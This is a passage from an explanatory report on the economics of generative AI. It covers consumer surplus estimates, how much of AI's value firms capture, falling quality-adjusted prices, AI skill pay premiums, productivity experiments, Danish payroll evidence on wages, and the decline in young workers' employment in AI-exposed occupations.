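| $7 | 47% |
| $20 | 42% |
| $55 | 28% |
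| $150 | 28% |
| $400 | 12% |

The average valuation is the area under this curve. Joining the points with straight lines gives about $98 a month, half of which comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400. But the typical user would have given up AI for about $3.

Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimated that AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024, based on $98 a month for each of 82.3 million users. That is about 0.33% of US GDP, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025). GDP counts what people pay, so it leaves out most of this surplus.

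It is unclear when people gave these answers. Collis dates the survey to the end of 2024, but *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same $98 average for July 2025. It also mentions a smaller survey from December 2024 with a median of only $0.52. If the later date is right, the $97 billion combines user numbers from 2024 with valuations from 2025 and is probably too high.

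Their newer survey, in March 2026, covered 1,908 users and made offers of up to $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Nguyen. All of the growth since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

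These totals are rough. About 12% of users refused even $500, and the calculation ignores any value above that, which makes the estimate too low. But the sample came from an online survey panel, whose members may be keener on technology than most people. The offers were also hypothetical. When Collis's team valued Facebook, real-money offers produced values 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones, but for AI the gap could be different, or hypothetical offers could even produce the higher values.

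### Comparing users' gains with sellers' revenue

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States in 2024, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article by Collis and Brynjolfsson quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Collis adds this to the $97 billion gain to consumers and concludes that consumers received about 93% of the total.

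Both figures are for the same country and year, but the $7 billion may include sales to businesses, while the survey asked individuals about their own use. The sellers' gain is also only the revenue left after costs. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending more than they earned, so their investors were in effect paying for part of the users' surplus.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not find a reliable figure for US consumer revenue in 2025, so they used a worldwide estimate of $14.2 billion, which must be higher. Comparing this with the July 2025 surplus implies that users received at least 89% of the value.

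A comparison for 2026 is harder because business customers now matter much more. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) report that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, and they link the acceleration to coding agents. If half of that revenue came from the United States, Collis's method would put the users' share at 78%. But firms that buy coding agents also get a surplus, which the survey did not cover, so 78% would understate the buyers' share.

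### What Nordhaus found about earlier technologies

In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked how much of the gain from new technology goes to the firms that introduce it. He looked at Schumpeterian profits, which are profits above the normal return on investment and risk-taking (NBER, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, 2004).

Three numbers determine these profits. Suppose innovation lowers costs by a fraction g each year, and innovating firms cut their prices by less than that, so that they keep a fraction a of each new saving. Every year, imitators and better products then wipe out a fraction d of the profits that remain. Leaving out growth in sales, the innovators' profit margin settles where the yearly addition, a × g, equals the yearly loss, d × margin:

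margin = a × g / d

If g is 3%, a is 40% and d is 20%, the margin is 6% of sales. Once the margin stops changing, prices fall as fast as costs.

Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001 kept about 7% of the gain from their innovations at first and lost about 20% of their remaining profit each year. Over time, they captured about 2.2% of the total value. These profits equaled 0.19% a year of the replacement cost of the firms' capital, a small part of ordinary corporate profit. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) reached the same conclusion after also estimating the profits for major industries.

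To see why copying matters so much, suppose a new method saves $100 a year forever, starting now. At a 10% annual discount rate, those savings are worth $1,100 today. The innovator keeps $50 in the first year, then loses a fixed fraction of its remaining profit to imitators each year.

| Profit lost to imitators each year | Innovator's total profit, in today's money | Share of the $1,100 |
|---|---|---|
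| None | $550 | 50% |
| 20% | $183 | 17% |
| 50% | $92 | 8% |
| All of it after one year | $50 | 5% |

With Nordhaus's estimates, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, and that amount falls by 20% a year. This comes to $26, or 2.3% of the total, close to Nordhaus's own figure of 2.2%.

The 2.2% is an average across very different industries. Drug companies with strong patents can keep much more, while better weather forecasting mostly benefits the public. The figure also covers only profits. If a company pays a researcher far more than the researcher could earn elsewhere, the extra pay counts as a company cost, not as part of the innovators' share.

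### How fast rivals catch up in AI

AI companies lose their advantages faster than Nordhaus's innovators did. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses OpenRouter data to follow individual versions of AI models. A typical frontier version lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share.

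A company can replace an old model with a new one, so its position lasts longer than that of any single model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year. If profits shrank at the same rate, an AI company that started with half of the gain would end up with 8% to 10% of it. But profits may shrink at a different rate, and customers on OpenRouter can switch models more easily than large firms with long contracts.

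Zhang and colleagues also estimated what happens when one developer improves its model and rivals don't respond. The profit it takes from rivals is only about three-quarters of the gain to buyers, after subtracting what they pay. So, at least in this market, competition between labs benefits buyers as well as moving customers from one lab to another.

### The falling price of a given capability

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text roughly the size of a word fragment. The price per token can be misleading, because a newer model may need more tokens for a task or may do it better. Researchers therefore estimate how much it costs to get the same quality as before.

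*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) tracked the cheapest model in each band of capability and adjusted for longer answers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Zhang and colleagues held capability, speed and other features constant and gave more weight to models that people used more.

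| Estimate | What cost $100 a year ago costs now |
|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey, per token | $3 |
| Korinek and McKelvey, adjusted for longer answers | $6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, same test score | $10 to $20 |
| Zhang and colleagues, same capability and features | $29 |
| Zhang and colleagues, average price customers paid | $83 |

The average price paid fell by only 17% a year because customers kept moving to better models. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Most of the saving comes from new models that offer the same ability for less, so a customer who never switches misses it.

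A seller is no worse off charging a lower price if its costs have fallen as much. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, and the rest of the fall to better chips and narrower profit margins. Most of the fall therefore came from lower costs, and competition passed the savings on to buyers, as in Nordhaus's account.

Consumer surplus doesn't grow as fast as AI capability gets cheaper. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted American AI output grew more than twentyfold in 2025, while spending on the compute behind it grew 2.4-fold. Consumer surplus rose by 58% in the year to July 2026. Much of the extra output probably went to businesses, and many people may get little more from a model that can solve harder mathematics problems. Korinek and McKelvey also warn that better test scores may not translate into economic value.

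### What could raise the sellers' share

The best results are getting more expensive, even as the cheapest models get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmark tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year because the models were larger and did more reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of puzzles. Agents that work for hours also use far more compute than a chatbot answering a question, so sellers are less likely to give them away.

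In the March 2026 survey, about three-quarters of users had no paid subscription. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that people see these products as close substitutes. A company can't charge much for an ordinary chatbot if a rival's free one is nearly as good. It can charge more for an agent that saves a firm a week of skilled work, until rivals offer a similar one.

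A lab could also sell its strongest model only to selected customers, or use it only internally. Rivals would then find the model harder to copy, and the lab could charge each customer closer to what the model is worth to them. If the market also became more concentrated, the lab could keep those prices for longer.

### What the surveys leave out

Consumer surplus does not include the losses of people whose work AI replaces. In a March 2026 survey, the average user valued AI at about $1,500 a year. A worker who valued it that much but moved to a job paying $5,000 less would be $3,500 a year worse off. About 20% of the users surveyed thought it at least somewhat likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years.

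The estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues leaves out harm to other people, such as losses to fraudsters who use AI to write convincing messages. The researchers note that it also omits possible addiction, loss of expertise and effects on scientific discovery.

The survey also leaves out some gains. Nearly half of the users surveyed used AI at work, and their answers may reflect how much easier AI makes their own day, but not what the employer gains when they get more done. People may also forget about AI built into other products, such as search engines.

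Finally, measuring value in dollars gives richer people more weight. Suppose AI saves two people the same amount of trouble. One earns $200,000 and would need $100 a month to give it up, while the other earns $20,000 and would need $20. The richer person's measured surplus is five times as large. In the American survey, people with higher incomes valued AI somewhat more, but the difference was no longer statistically clear after the researchers accounted for how much people used it.

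In a study of ten other digital products, Collis found that valuations rose by about 0.68% for each 1% increase in a country's income per person. At that rate, people in a country twice as rich would get about 60% more surplus in dollars, but it would be a smaller share of their income.

### How a small share can make a few people very rich

Suppose AI produces $1 trillion of value a year and the AI companies keep 2% of it, or $20 billion. If a billion users share the other $980 billion equally, each gets $980. If 5,000 founders, employees and investors share the $20 billion equally, each gets $4 million a year. Shareholders can also become rich before most of the profit arrives, because companies earning $20 billion a year would be worth $500 billion at 25 times yearly profit.

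Investors can also greatly overestimate how much of the gains companies will keep. Nordhaus calculated that the rise of close to $6 trillion in technology shares between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the gains from much faster productivity growth. By his own estimates of what innovators keep, the rise should have been about $400 billion.

The same arithmetic applies to AI companies. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic would need to earn about $51 billion a year to justify its $1.27 trillion value after its first day of trading. If it kept 2.2% of the value it created, it would have to create about $2.3 trillion a year. If it kept 20%, about $255 billion would be enough.

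## What AI skills and AI use add to other workers' pay

The consumer surplus estimates measure what people would need to be paid to give up AI, which can include the value of an easier working day. They don't show whether anyone's wages rose. Most studies find a large skill premium, which is the extra pay that employers advertise for people with AI skills. This is different from the increase in pay an accountant or a teacher gets after starting to use AI. In the best data, that increase was close to zero, though those data end in December 2024.

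### What employers advertise

Researchers usually measure the pay premium for AI skills by comparing pay in job adverts that ask for them with pay in adverts that don't. The standard baseline is *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (final version 2021), by Azar, Alekseeva and colleagues, which uses American online adverts from 2010 to 2019. Job Market Monitor (2022) lists its main results. More recently, a team at Oxford analysed more than 10 million British adverts, according to the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026). PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* draws on over a billion adverts from 27 countries and territories.

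| Study | What it compares | Premium for AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, US | Adverts for the same job title | 5% |
| Azar and colleagues, US | Adverts from the same firm | 11% |
| Oxford team, UK | Candidates with and without AI skills | 23% |
| PwC, worldwide | Adverts in the same sector | 62% |

The studies cover different countries and years, but much of the spread in their estimates probably comes from which adverts they compare. PwC compares all the AI adverts in a sector with all the others, which in a retail company can mean comparing a data scientist with a shop assistant. Its premium is 118% in consumer markets, where such contrasts are common, and 16% in government. When Azar and colleagues compared adverts with the same job title, most of the pay difference disappeared.

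The AI pay premium also depends on the employer. In the 2010–2019 data, firms that advertised many AI jobs also offered higher pay for their other jobs, so part of the raw premium came from working at a richer firm. *Pay and Beyond* (2025), which examined about ten million American vacancies from 2018 to 2025, found that the premium rose most at small and medium-sized firms after generative AI arrived in late 2022, while it was weaker at the large companies in the S&P 500.

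The IMF's *The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026) reports that American and British job adverts listing a new skill, in AI or another field, offer about 3% more pay. Adverts that list several new skills offer up to 15% more. The report draws on research by Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*. All of these figures are for advertised pay, and the person hired may earn more or less.

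### Computers, pencils and pay

Job adverts that mention AI can show a pay premium even if AI skills add nothing to anyone's pay. Suppose there are 100 adverts for programmers at $100,000 and 100 for clerks at $50,000. Half of the programmer adverts and a tenth of the clerk adverts mention AI, and mentioning AI doesn't change the salary in either occupation. The 60 adverts that mention AI offer $91,700 on average and the other 140 offer $67,900, a premium of 35%. The premium exists only because programmers are better paid and their adverts mention AI more often.

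Economists had the same debate about computers in the 1990s. Alan Krueger estimated in 1993 that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than similar workers who didn't, and many people took this as the return to computer skills. In 1997, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar premium for computers in German surveys, but they also found large premiums for using a calculator, a telephone or a pencil, and for sitting down at work. Employers don't pay extra for the ability to use a pencil. Office workers use pencils and earn more for other reasons, so the computer premium may not be a return to computer skills either.

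Controlling for occupation and education reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because two people with the same job title and degree can still differ in ability. A cleaner test is to assign AI skills at random. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 1,725 British and American professionals with hiring experience compared invented CVs 22,195 times. A program randomly varied whether each CV mentioned AI skills and whether a company, a professional body or a university had certified them. Recruiters looking for software engineers were most interested in candidates with online certificates, whose chance of an interview reached 72%.

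So recruiters respond to AI skills on a CV, whoever the candidate is, but this doesn't establish a pay premium. The choices were hypothetical and concerned interviews, not salaries. A recruiter may also treat an AI certificate as a sign that someone learns quickly, in which case another certificate might have worked as well.

### Who gets more done with AI

For people who use AI in an ordinary job, we can start with how much more they produce. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied the 5,172 customer-support agents mentioned earlier. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so they could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies that agents could use or ignore.

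The 15% average rise in issues resolved per hour was spread unevenly. The least skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced became slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. A separate AI company had built the assistant using records of past chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed the best agents' habits on to the others.

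Other early experiments found the same pattern. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better, and the weaker writers gained more. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited AI, work quality rose by 43% for consultants who had scored below average beforehand and by 17% for the others. On a task chosen because AI would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

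In an experiment, Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The average effect was about zero. Owners who had been doing well before the experiment earned roughly 15% to 20% more with the adviser, while those who had been struggling did about 10% worse. A plausible reason is that a business owner has to work out which advice is good, whereas a support agent can paste in a suggested reply.

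In May 2025 MIT disowned a much-cited paper that had seemed to provide the strongest evidence that AI helps the best people most, saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student, reported that an AI tool had nearly doubled the output of the top materials scientists at a large company and done little for the bottom third. Articles written before MIT's announcement, and some written since, still cite the paper.

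### Software developers

The results of experiments on programmers vary widely. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier ones. In one, developers with AI wrote a very basic web server in 56% less time, but that task is unlike most programming and probably common in the models' training data. Field experiments found output gains of 14% to 51%, measured in lines of code, saved changes or requests to merge code. Developers can raise all of these measures by writing longer code or splitting work into smaller pieces.

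To avoid this, Becker and colleagues at METR had 16 experienced developers list their tasks in advance. The 246 real tasks averaged two hours each and came from large open-source projects the developers had worked on for about five years. The team then randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task.

| Change in completion time with AI | |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
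| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI slowed the developers down without their noticing. The result applies to people who knew their code very well and worked to high quality standards with the tools of early 2025. It is imprecise because the study had 16 developers, and the plausible range is 2% to 39% slower.

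METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study were 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4% faster. Neither estimate rules out zero effect, with ranges of 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and 15% faster to 9% slower for the recruits.

By then, though, many developers did not want to work without AI even for pay, which METR had cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them by hand. AI helps most on those tasks, so METR considers the data unreliable and the true speed-up probably larger.

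Surveys that ask workers directly give much bigger numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project barely needed a dashboard, they haven't produced a week's worth of value.

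Even the lower figure may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and developers in the 2025 experiment misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

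### The Danish pay records

None of these studies tracked pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to do so, linking surveys on chatbot use to government payroll records in Denmark. Firms there can hire and fire about as easily as in the United States, and most of the workers studied negotiate their pay every year.

Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 replied each time. They worked in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including accountants, journalists, software developers, teachers and office clerks. Payroll records showed every respondent's monthly earnings, hours and occupation before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

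Chatbot use was widespread by late 2024. About 43% of workers had employers who encouraged it, and 6% had employers who banned it. Among workers whose employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used a chatbot at work and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Among workers who got no help from their employers, 41% had tried one.

In the records, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. But they had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots could not have caused the gap.

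Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, measuring how the gap between users and non-users changed after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If users earned 9% more than non-users before the launch and 9% more two years later, the estimated effect would be zero. They found effects close to zero on earnings, hours and hourly wages, and their estimates rule out an average effect on earnings larger than 2%. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, among daily chatbot users, or among people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

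If AI lowered pay for everyone in an occupation, this method would miss it, because pay for users and non-users would fall together and the gap between them would stay the same. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for signs of this and found none. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% of the country's total hours and earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

### How much of the saved time reaches pay

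The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), also estimated pass-through, the share of a productivity gain that workers receive as higher pay. Users reported how much time chatbots saved them and estimated how much chatbots had raised their pay. The average time saving was 2.8% of working hours, far less than the 15% or more in many experiments. From these answers, Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that only 3% to 7% of the saving reached pay, with the higher figure at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

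If AI saves 2.8% of the working time of someone earning $60,000, the saved time is worth $1,680 a year. If 3% to 7% of that value is passed on in pay, the worker gets a raise of between $50 and $118 a year.

The 3% to 7% estimate rests on what workers said, because the payroll data can't detect an effect that small. If the whole 2.8% had reached pay, the records would have shown it. If half had, pay would have risen by 1.4%, which is within the newer version's 2% margin. The 2025 version, which followed pay only to June 2024, had a margin of 1%, which would rule out pass-through above about a third. Humlum and Vestergaard advised caution about the estimate and left it out of the main text in 2026.

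Even so, pass-through looks low. Studies of other changes in firms' productivity typically find that 5% to 15% reaches pay, and the American patent study described earlier found about 30%. Several explanations are possible:

- Workers may overestimate the time they save, as the developers in METR's experiment did. This can't be the whole story, because the same workers said that their pay had hardly changed.
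- An employer who didn't ask for the tool, or doesn't know how much it helps, has little reason to pay for the result.
- Anyone can learn to use a chatbot. If rival applicants use the same one, a worker can't threaten to leave with a scarce skill, and the employer or its customers keep the gain.
- Some workers may take the gain as easier or more interesting work. METR's median respondent claimed to be willing to give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, though METR regards this evidence as weak. In Denmark, however, 85% of users put saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks.

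Some of the saved time also went into work that AI had created. About 8% of Danish chatbot users had new tasks because of chatbots, rising to about 17% where employers promoted chatbot use. Teachers, for example, had to check whether pupils had used AI for their homework. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work.

The clearest change in the payroll data was that chatbot users moved into new occupations more than non-users did. By December 2024 the difference was equivalent to about 4% of a full-time job per user, and it was largest in IT support. Earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But most of those other Danes had not switched occupation, and people often change jobs to earn more, so the 12-point gap doesn't measure the effect of AI. The move may also have led to the AI use, if people who had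 just started an unfamiliar job turned to a chatbot for help.

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) report a result more favourable to workers in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. They found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's launch. However, they compared occupations, and an occupation's average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If eight people earn $100,000 and two juniors earn $50,000, the average is $90,000. If one junior leaves and isn't replaced, the average rises to about $94,400. This may have happened here, since young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind.

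PwC found that staff costs per employee rose 24% between 2018 and 2025 at companies in the most AI-exposed sectors and 17% in the least exposed. It did not observe whether any of these companies used AI. It also reports a 68% rise at "superstar" companies, but it picked those for their fast growth in revenue per employee, and such firms would probably have raised pay even without AI.

The Danish data are two years old and describe chatbots. Agents that complete whole tasks on their own came into wide use later. The workers in METR's survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. If even part of that increase is real, employers have more to share with workers than they did in 2024. Nobody has yet repeated the Danish study for 2026.

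### Whether AI takes the easy part or the expert part

In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson offer a theory of which workers will eventually gain. They propose that a job's pay depends on the scarcity of the knowledge it requires. Most jobs combine tasks that few people can do with tasks that many can do, so the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes.

Suppose an employee spends half the day on expert work worth $60 an hour and half on simple work worth $20, and earns the average of $40 an hour. If software takes over the simple work, the employee can spend the whole day on expert work and could earn up to $60. If it takes over the expert work, only the $20 tasks are left, and many more people can do the job. This assumes that each task keeps the same value and that there is enough expert work to fill the day. If there isn't enough, the employer needs fewer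 people.

Autor and Thompson therefore expect pay and employment to move in opposite directions. Removing a job's easy tasks should raise pay but leave fewer people qualified, while removing its expert tasks should lower pay but let more people in. They found both patterns in four decades of American data.

Computers took over accounting clerks' routine calculations and data entry and left them the problems that need judgement. There are fewer accounting clerks than there were in 1980, and they are better paid. But for inventory clerks, computers took over the record-keeping and pricing that had required training, so more of their work was physical handling of stock. Their numbers grew and their pay fell.

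PwC's *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026) estimates that AI raises the expertise required in jobs that make up 22% of adverts and lowers it in jobs that make up 52%. The other 26% of adverts are for jobs with little exposure to AI. If that is right, and if Autor and Thompson's pattern holds, AI would push pay down in more jobs than it would push pay up. But this is a prediction about pay, not a measurement, and PwC's estimates depend on judgements about what AI can do, which change quickly.

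### Whether AI works alone or as an assistant

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model firms in which less knowledgeable people handle the ordinary cases and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable colleague. In their model, how the gains from AI are divided depends on whether AI can do the work by itself or can only advise a person who does it.

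An example with invented numbers shows why. A junior employee handles 100 cases a month, each worth $50 if someone solves it. The junior can solve 60 alone, which is worth $3,000. A senior can solve 400 difficult cases a month, enough to cover the 40 that each of ten juniors can't solve, so the team earns $50,000. If each junior gets $3,500, the senior gets the remaining $15,000.

Now suppose an AI agent can do everything the junior does and costs $2,000 a month. The senior can replace the ten juniors with ten agents and keep $30,000. A junior can accept $2,000 to stay on the team or work alone for $3,000, and is worse off either way. Cheap agents would probably also push down the $50 price, which would hurt the junior further.

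If the AI can only give advice, the outcome reverses. Suppose that with a $200 assistant the junior can solve 90 cases alone. The junior can now earn $4,300 working independently, more than the old wage, so an employer has to offer at least that much. Each junior passes on 10 cases instead of 40, so one senior can support 40 juniors instead of ten. Unless many more juniors enter the business, seniors' pay falls because they have to compete for teams.

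Software development is moving towards AI that works alone, as experienced developers hand coding agents the work they used to give to junior colleagues. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer support, the AI assistant only suggested replies, and novices gained most. Ide and Talamàs also find that the economy produces more when AI can work alone, so restricting AI to an advisory role would help the least knowledgeable workers but reduce total output.

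Autor and Thompson's theory would predict lower pay at the support desk, because the assistant supplies the expert part of the job, while in Ide and Talamàs's model the least knowledgeable people gain. Both can happen at once. For example, if the assistant lets people from $15-an-hour jobs do support work, and the wage there falls from $20 to $18 as a result, the newcomers gain $3 an hour and the existing agents lose $2. The Danes who moved into IT support while using chatbots may be early examples of such newcomers, but by the end of 2024 Danish records showed no matching loss for people already in these occupations.

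## Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

The Danish pay records follow people who already had jobs. If a firm responds to AI by hiring fewer beginners, its existing employees lose nothing, and a comparison of AI users with non-users misses the people it would have hired. To detect this effect, economists score occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations.

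### How economists score exposure

Most scores of exposure to AI start from O*NET, a database that lists the tasks in about 800 American occupations. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues gave a task 1 point if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, half a point if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. A job with four equally important tasks that score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 gets 0.625.

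This score measures what AI could do, whether or not people use it that way. In a 2026 report for Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built a stricter score that counts a feasible task only if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a person, then averages across tasks, weighted by the time each takes. If people in the job above hand the first task entirely to Claude, get its help with the second and do the other two themselves, the score drops to 0.375. For computing and mathematical occupations, Eloundou's measure covers 94% of tasks and the stricter one covers 33%.

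Anthropic has Claude classify samples of its own conversations as automated or assisting use. Asking for a finished report is automated use because the person delegates the task, and asking for comments on a draft is assisting use because the person works with the model. Economists read automated use as a sign that AI substitutes for workers and assisting use as a sign that it complements them. These signs are imperfect, because an assistant that lets two people do the work of three can also eliminate a job. The data also cover only one company's users.

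### The 19% gap

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms that employ over 26 million Americans. Their August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They divided occupations into fifths by Eloundou's AI exposure score.

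Across all ages, employment rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4%, so there was no sign of widespread job loss. Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently:

| Employment of 22 to 25 year-olds | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

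If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, its index would be 110. It is 89, which is 19% lower. Only about half of that gap is a fall in employment. The other half is growth that occurred elsewhere but not in the exposed occupations.

On the same measure, the gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported headline gaps of 13% and then 16%, but those came from regressions that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't comparable with the 19% figure.

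Total employment of 22 to 25 year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures monthly, reports that young women are more affected than young men, partly because about 65% of young women worked in those two fifths, compared with 51% of young men.

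The gap opened through hiring. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both fallen for workers of every age. Departures of young workers fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in other jobs, so layoffs don't explain the gap.

Base pay hardly changed. Average pay can hide pay cuts when a firm stops hiring low-paid beginners, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at people who stayed with their employer and at new hires. Real pay grew slightly more slowly for stayers in exposed jobs, whatever their age. Starting pay for young new hires was not clearly related to exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs, and employers may be slow to cut wages.

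The best evidence that AI is involved is that delegating work to AI and using it for assistance were linked to different changes in employment. In occupations where automated use was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, employment of 22 to 25 year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less, and the effect faded with age. Assisting use had no clear effect on young workers and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. The fall in exposed jobs was also steepest in the states that use Claude most.

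### Explanations other than AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. They tested several rival explanations by adjusting the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. This table uses firms they could follow from 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
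| Whether people can do the job from home | −17 |
| Share of adverts offering remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8, not clearly different from zero |

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the most rate-sensitive jobs, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for rates does not change the results. The adjustment relies on how occupations reacted to rate changes before 2020, mostly in goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference.

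Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it accounts for much of the fall in junior hiring in exposed jobs, perhaps because beginners are harder to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a decline. They attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts.

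Adjusting for education cuts the gap in half, from 18 points to 9. In a second sample, of firms followed from 2021, it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which is not clearly different from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may have its effect through education, because models are best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. Adjusting for degrees would then remove part of the effect they want to measure. Education and exposure are hard to separate, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. Among occupations where few people have degrees, the exposed ones also shrank while the least exposed grew, which gives their reply some support.

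Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in them had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, compared with 2018–2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so a return to normal doesn't explain the other 17 or so. A slower shift against young office workers that began earlier might still explain them. With the broadest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford lab thinks causes other than AI probably drove the decline before then.

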